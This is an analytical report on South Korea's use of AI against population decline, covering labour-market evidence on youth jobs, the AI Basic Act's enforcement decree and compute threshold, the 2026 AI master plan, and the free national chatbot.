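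If two-thirds of workers each save 9.2% of their hours, they free up about 6% of all working time. That roughly equals the labor lost over six years by a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year.

However, workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive*, reported a correlation of 0.08 between time saved and increases in the amount of work done, which means that differences in time saved account for less than 1% of the differences in added work. The correlation with improvements in quality was 0.09. People's estimates of their own time are noisy, which would weaken any correlation, and AI users might all be producing a little more regardless of how much time they report saving. Still, the survey provides little evidence that workers have turned the time they saved into more output.

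AI could also let employers get the same work done with fewer people. If ten clerks each save 10% of their time and one retires, the other nine can cover the work without a replacement, even though none of them reports producing more. The employer has to redistribute tasks for this to happen. The Bank of Korea now recommends this kind of reorganisation and thinks policy should focus less on getting more people to use AI.

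### Young workers

On 30 October 2025, two days before Lee's proposal at APEC, the Bank of Korea published evidence that AI might be reducing demand for young workers. In *AI Diffusion and Youth Employment*, Oh and Han (2025) used National Pension Service records to count jobs by age and industry. Over three years, the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000, with 208,000 of that decline in industries with high AI exposure. The number held by people in their fifties rose by 209,000, including 146,000 in the same industries.

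Oh and Han think the reason is the kind of work junior staff do. AI easily takes over routine tasks that a company can write down, such as organising data or drafting documents. It is more likely to assist than replace people whose work depends on experience and social skills. They found no clear effect on wages, perhaps because employers can stop hiring more easily than they can reduce pay.

Population explains some of the pattern. Korea has fewer people in their twenties than before, as Oh acknowledged in Asia Business Daily's *AI Expansion Hits Young People Harder... 200,000 Jobs Lost Over Three Years*, and the generation now in its fifties is very large. But a smaller young population should reduce youth employment in every kind of industry, and almost all of the loss was in industries with high AI exposure.

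In August 2026 the central bank extended its count of lost youth jobs to four years. The total had reached 285,000, and 94% of the losses were still in industries highly exposed to AI. Youth employment had fallen by 31.4% in information services and 16.6% in computer programming, according to Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026).

According to the same update, unemployment among young people with four-year degrees rose to 7.0%, compared with 5.4% for those with less education. Before generative AI, the two groups had similar rates. In Asia Business Daily's *AI Accelerates Youth Unemployment* (2026), Oh attributes the difference to AI's effect on the analytical work that graduates usually do. These figures count against the demographic argument, because if AI were only filling vacancies that had too few young applicants, those applicants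 should still find work easily.

AI is probably not the only cause. Oh also mentions companies that hired too many people after the pandemic and a longstanding preference for experienced staff. In its October 2026 research, the bank adds that the chip industry drives growth but creates relatively few regular jobs, and that labour rules are inflexible (Jun (2026), in *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality*). The best evidence for a separate effect of AI is that youth employment fell more where companies used it to automate tasks than where they used it to assist people, a difference that over-hiring alone would not obviously produce.

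If the decline continues, it could make the later shortage worse. A company that hires few beginners now will have few experienced workers in 15 years, when the working-age population will be much smaller. Oh thinks that companies may see this danger and change course, and that young people, who use AI most, may eventually benefit most from it.

### Care, factories and the regions

The evidence on youth jobs supports the main objection to relying on AI, which is that it may reduce the need for junior office workers while care homes, factories and rural areas remain short of people. *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies* also supports this objection. It compares Korean regions with different exposure to technology and finds that AI and other digital technologies hurt the employment of highly skilled and female workers, especially in services outside information technology. Earlier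 waves of computers and robots had mainly affected less-skilled men in manufacturing.

Surplus workers in one occupation or region do not easily fill shortages in another. Chang and colleagues found that graduates in jobs with high AI exposure usually moved to similar jobs when they changed occupation. An unemployed programmer in Seoul may not have the skills or the desire to do care work in a rural county.

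Supporters reply that this picture is too focused on chatbots and offices. Darcie Draudt-Véjares and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, argue that AI can also help with physically demanding work in manufacturing, farming and services. They say East Asian governments see AI mainly as a way to make better use of scarce workers, because politics and law limit immigration.

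The best support for this reply comes from factories. Korea has 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, more than any other country. Jiyeun Chang describes an electronics company that introduced AI to inspect components and cut its inspection staff from 20 or 30 people to two or three. The remaining workers took on engineering tasks such as managing the AI and analysing data. A factory that could not find 20 inspectors would benefit from such a system.

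But the firms and regions that most need help have adopted AI least. According to the Korea Labor Institute, 5.0% of Korean workplaces had adopted AI at the end of 2023, including 16.9% of those with at least 500 employees and 2.4% of small and medium-sized firms. The rate was 6.0% in the Seoul region and 0.8% in Jeolla and Jeju, in the largely rural south-west. These figures are old. The National Assembly Budget Office expects the national rate to rise from 6% in 2025 to 50% over the next decade, but also expects smaller productivity gains than in the United States and Britain because Korea relies so much on manufacturing (Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's manufacturing focus may limit AI productivity gains, report says*).

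Unions may also slow the change. Without a safety net and a believable plan for displaced workers, resisting automation is the rational choice for most of them, according to experts cited by The Korea Times (2026). The labour shortage the country will face in 2050 does little to help a worker who is 50 now.

At a Bank of Korea symposium in February 2026, Kim Hyun-chul, a professor at Yonsei University's medical school, recommended bringing in foreign workers for elderly care first and investing in robots and AI for the medium and long term. Financial News' *An Aging Korean Society* (2026) also reports that Lee Jong-gwan, a Yonsei economist, thinks labour shortages are already pushing companies to automate, and that this shifts demand towards skilled workers more than it reduces total employment. Jong-Wha Lee doubts that immigration can do much, because the working-age population is shrinking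 too fast.

Supporters also propose longer careers. Jong-Wha Lee points out that older Koreans already have one of the highest employment rates in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and are better educated than earlier generations. He wants a higher retirement age and more retraining, and thinks AI may particularly help older people with strong skills, though those with weak skills are at greater risk.

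Past experience suggests retraining will be difficult. Chang and colleagues found that among prime-age workers who had lost a job with high AI exposure and low complementarity, 31% were back in the same kind of job within a year and 19% had moved to one where AI was more likely to help them. Hardly any older workers found either kind of job, while 25% found jobs with low AI exposure. Such moves might fill some manual vacancies, but they would also waste many of the skills that longer careers are supposed to preserve.

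Later retirement could also make it harder for young people to start their careers. Lawmakers want to raise the statutory retirement age from 60 to 65. In the opinion piece *Korea's AI ambitions meet demographic reality* (2025), consultant Charles Chang accepts that this is unavoidable but warns that it will block young people unless companies create new entry routes for them. He wants phased retirement and less physically demanding roles for older staff, and paid internships and apprenticeships for younger people. Without such measures, AI and later retirement would both favour workers who already have jobs.

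### AI and the birth rate

Like the ministry's 2024 estimate, these studies concern work and output, not whether AI leads people to have more children. Lee's remarks at APEC could refer to either subject, but when he spoke specifically about reversing the fall in births, he proposed child allowances.

AI might raise or lower births. If it saves a parent 3.7 hours a week and the employer lets the parent go home, combining work and family becomes easier. But the Bank of Korea wants companies to use the saved hours for more valuable work, which may raise output but would leave the parent with no more time than before. AI could also lower births if it makes first jobs harder to find, because graduates without work may put off marriage. Jong-Wha Lee identifies the growing share of people who never marry as a main cause of low fertility.

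To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to follow marriages and births among similar workers whose employers adopted AI at different times. The recent rise in births does not show which is larger, because officials attribute it to other causes.

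## The law in force and the first master plan, November 2025 to December 2026

The AI Basic Act left many details to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which mostly chose the less burdensome option for companies. A month after the Act took effect, the government published its first AI master plan. Unlike the Act, the plan addresses population decline, mainly in care, farming and the armed forces.

### The enforcement decree

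On 12 November 2025, eleven days after Lee's proposal at APEC, the Ministry of Science and ICT published a draft of the enforcement decree. Its press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that officials focused on promoting AI rather than regulating it. Bae called the decree an "institutional cornerstone" for Korea's place among the top three AI powers. The release does not mention births, ageing or a shortage of workers.

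Several provisions save companies work. A firm that already meets similar duties under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, does not have to meet them again. If a developer has fulfilled the duties for a high-impact system, the company that offers it to customers counts as having fulfilled them too. A firm that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer and can take 30 more. The ministry also planned to help pay for the voluntary impact assessments.

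Operators of high-impact AI must publish their main safeguards, except trade secrets, on their websites. This might help the rejected job applicant in Park's example, who could read the safeguards without being a "user" but would first have to find out which software the employer had used.

The final rules may exclude many such systems. According to Digital Today, AI does not count as high-impact if a person intervenes in the final decision. Depending on how strictly the ministry judges this, it might be enough for a recruiter to glance at the software's ranking of 500 applicants and approve it. The exclusion could also cover much of the AI that an ageing country wants in hospitals and public offices, where doctors and officials would still make the final decisions but handle more cases.

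When the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the ministry promised a grace period on fines of at least a year and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the country. The limit on investigations may matter more than the grace period, because for most breaches a fine can only follow an investigation. The ministry will probably not contact a firm that lacks the required risk-management plan unless serious harm has already occurred.

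Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director general for AI policy, defended this caution by saying that Korea had not taken this path before. In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), written for the Korea Economic Institute of America, Henry Haggard argues that Korea leads the world in AI rules that are in force. He notes that the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk AI until December 2027. His comparison of dates is fair, but Korea's lead is smaller in practice as long as the ministry neither fines companies nor routinely checks on them.

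### The compute threshold

In setting the limits of the Act's safety duty, officials had in mind a situation in which highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable. Under the decree, a system must meet three conditions before the duty applies:

- its training used at least 10^26 computing operations in total;
- it uses cutting-edge technology;
- its risks could broadly and significantly affect people's basic rights.

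Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 but is only about a third of Korea's threshold of 10^26, which California also uses.

A fixed threshold may miss some capable models, because better training methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. The draft decree allowed the ministry to add risk criteria as technology advances, but only for systems already above the threshold. The government would have to lower the threshold to cover a smaller but more dangerous model.

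Korean developers have far less money for computing than their American rivals and are less likely to reach the 10^26 threshold. The threshold therefore probably places little burden on domestic industry, but it also leaves the ministry with no right under this article to accident reports on a capable model trained with less computing.

### The December 2025 amendments

The Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. Some changes applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest from 21 July. The amendments give AI products priority in public purchasing, provide for AI research institutes, and support people who struggle to use AI, including older people.

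The purchasing rule could matter a good deal to young companies, since a ministry or public hospital can be their first large customer. In the AI master plan, the government describes itself as the AI industry's first customer and wants to use public contracts to test Korean products. It also asks the procurement agency to favour technology that disabled and older people can use, and to list such products separately from early 2027.

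### The AI master plan

The presidential AI council and the ministry published the plan in February 2026. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries, 266 of them due by the end of 2026. The government opens the plan by saying that the economy is at a critical juncture and that AI is a key means of restoring growth and improving people's lives. It then cites the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025.

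The main targets follow from this competitive case. The government wants at least 50,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of 2028. By 2030 it wants to raise Korea's share of the world market for system chips, which process data rather than store it, from about 3% to at least 10%. It also wants Korea to be among the top three in humanoid robots by 2028 and, by 2030, first in manufacturing and in "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots and vehicles.

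Population decline comes up further on, as a problem for particular services and industries. These are the main passages in the AI master plan:

| Area | Problem | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Care and welfare | Low births, ageing, isolation and fewer people of working age | Bring care robots and safety sensors to market by early 2030; change welfare laws so that people need not apply for every benefit |
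| Armed forces | Troop numbers fall from 450,000 to 350,000 by 2040 | Use AI in logistics and administration first; deploy unmanned systems alongside troops by 2030 |
| Military officers | Fewer potential recruits and too few junior officers | Offer AI master's degrees during service from 2027 |
| Farming | A shrinking and ageing rural workforce | Develop smart farms, farm robots and self-driving machinery |
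| Medicine | More ageing and chronic illness, with medical staff unevenly spread | Support remote consultations between doctors with AI from 2028 |
| Regional industry | Young people leave and those who remain grow older | Turn 25 industrial complexes into test sites for AI |
| Arms exports | Ageing and shrinking populations push armies towards unmanned weapons | Become one of the four largest arms exporters by 2030 |

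The demographic case is clearest in the military passage. If 350,000 troops have to do the work of 450,000, each must do about 29% more. An army has to match its opponents, so its task does not shrink with the population. In November 2025, Lee had justified his "elite smart force" on grounds of self-reliance, but in the plan the government cites a "population cliff".

In the broader passage on care, the government describes a combined crisis of low births, ageing and suicide, and warns that the fall in the working-age population is slowing the economy. Care robots could directly ease the shortage of care workers, while the proposed welfare changes would let the state use data to offer benefits before people ask for them. The laws to be amended include those on child allowance and on low births and ageing, so a new parent might receive an allowance without filling in a form. That would be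 convenient, but it is unlikely to affect the birth rate much.

A task about researchers also mentions childbirth. The government worries that childbirth, childcare and military service interrupt the careers of people with advanced AI training, and it wants to help them combine research with family life. Here it is supporting parents to benefit AI development, rather than using AI to deal with low births.

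A measure's effect is hard to infer from the reason given for it, as factory automation shows. The government wants 40% of manufacturing to adopt autonomous production by 2030, which could save far more labour than care robots. Yet it justifies this target by citing competition with countries such as Japan and Germany, and the factory task does not mention population decline. The technology will still help small firms that cannot find workers if they adopt it. The plan provides for test sites and support for such firms, which the Korea Labor Institute's figures suggest they need.

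Elsewhere in the plan, the government prepares for AI to eliminate jobs. It asks the labour ministry for retraining, a stronger safety net and, by mid-2027, a system to compensate people who lose income or opportunities. Planning for both too few workers and too few jobs is sensible, given the Bank of Korea's evidence on young people. But the division of work favours technology, with 121 of the 326 recommendations going to the science ministry and 17 to the welfare ministry.

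In the plan, the council welcomes the AI Basic Act's support for industry but finds the Act's regulatory clauses and detailed rules insufficiently clear, fair, workable or consistent with international practice. It had considered delaying the Act but settled for proposing later changes because of practical constraints, including the need to negotiate with the Assembly.

The council wants each ministry to update the laws for its own field. The science ministry would then remove overlapping duties under the Act. If health, finance and the other ministries all did so, the high-impact category might have little remaining effect. The government also wants test zones in which AI companies may do anything the law does not forbid. These would restore, in limited areas, much of the "allow first, regulate later" principle that the Assembly had left out.

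### Questions from companies

Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure how to comply. Jo (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about what counts as high-impact AI. The figures suggest that some companies take the Act seriously even without fines, though they do not show how many comply.

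Many of the transparency questions concern labels. A company can mark AI-generated content visibly, or invisibly with data that only software can read. If it chooses an invisible mark, it must also tell people at least once, in text or sound, that AI made the content. This notice informs ordinary viewers, who cannot see the mark, but critics say it removes most of the benefit of using an invisible one.

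A legal expert quoted by Jo makes the stronger point that the developer of a model is often the only company able to embed an invisible mark. The Act puts the duty on AI operators without distinguishing between those who build a model and those who offer a service with it. In September an Assembly committee was considering a bill to divide the duty between them.

The doubt about which systems count as high-impact AI comes from the words "significant effect" in the Act's definition. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks people can reasonably disagree about what those words mean, and wants the Assembly or the government to define them in binding law rather than a ministry notice. The vagueness burdens even firms whose systems turn out to be exempt, because they still have to check whether the definition covers them.

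These questions will matter more once the ministry can impose fines, on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry promised a grace period of "at least" a year and announced no end date when the Act took effect, so it could extend the period while the Assembly clarifies the rules.

### Third place in 2026

In August 2026 Bae told the cabinet that Korea had become one of the top three AI powers. The next day he welcomed an evaluation by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, that ranked Korea a "clear third" behind the United States and China, according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*. The ministry had made a similar claim on 29 May, citing Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Stanford University's AI Index.

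The Intelligence Index combines models' scores on tests of skills such as reasoning and coding, so a national ranking based on it reflects the quality of a country's models. Korea has made real progress since 2024, when it had one "notable" model. Several Korean companies now build competitive models, including Trillion Labs and KT, which are outside the government's main model programme.

But third place does not show how far Korea is behind the leaders, and the index does not measure how widely farms, factories or care homes use AI. Bae partly acknowledged this, saying Korea still had a long way to go and had to turn its models into tools that industry and the public use extensively.

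The AI Basic Act probably contributed little to the result, since the ministry was already claiming third place four months after the Act took effect. In May, Bae called the supply of GPUs the government's biggest achievement and said researchers no longer seemed to complain about a shortage, Digital Today reported. The ministry was then working towards 260,000 GPUs by 2030.

### The free national chatbot

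The government's main plan for wider use of AI is "AI for All", which puts Lee's idea of an AI basic society into practice. Every resident is to have free access, without usage limits, to a general-purpose chatbot and an agent that helps with public services. In May the ministry expected to start as early as November 2026, but by September the planned start was December. The service is to stay free through 2028, and Bae wants the state and companies to share the cost of keeping it free after that.

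Lee presented the plan at an AI summit in San Francisco in July 2026. He wants Korea to supply the world's memory chips, adopt AI faster and more broadly than any other country, and spread the technology's benefits. The ministry particularly wants to reach older and disadvantaged people, some of whom may need training as well as access. It has increased the number of its AI learning centres from 37 to 69.

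A chatbot could help a pensioner claim a benefit or save a small business an hour of paperwork, but it is less likely to make up for missing workers. Haggard argues that a government can decide to provide access, but that what people gain depends on how AI changes their work and the decisions made about them. The Bank of Korea's survey, which found little link between time saved and work done, supports this argument.

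Haggard also thinks Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how these systems affect hiring, credit and public services. This gap is serious because the ministry investigates only exceptional cases. The benefit to Korean AI companies is more certain, because the service will run on domestic models and could bring them up to 51 million users.
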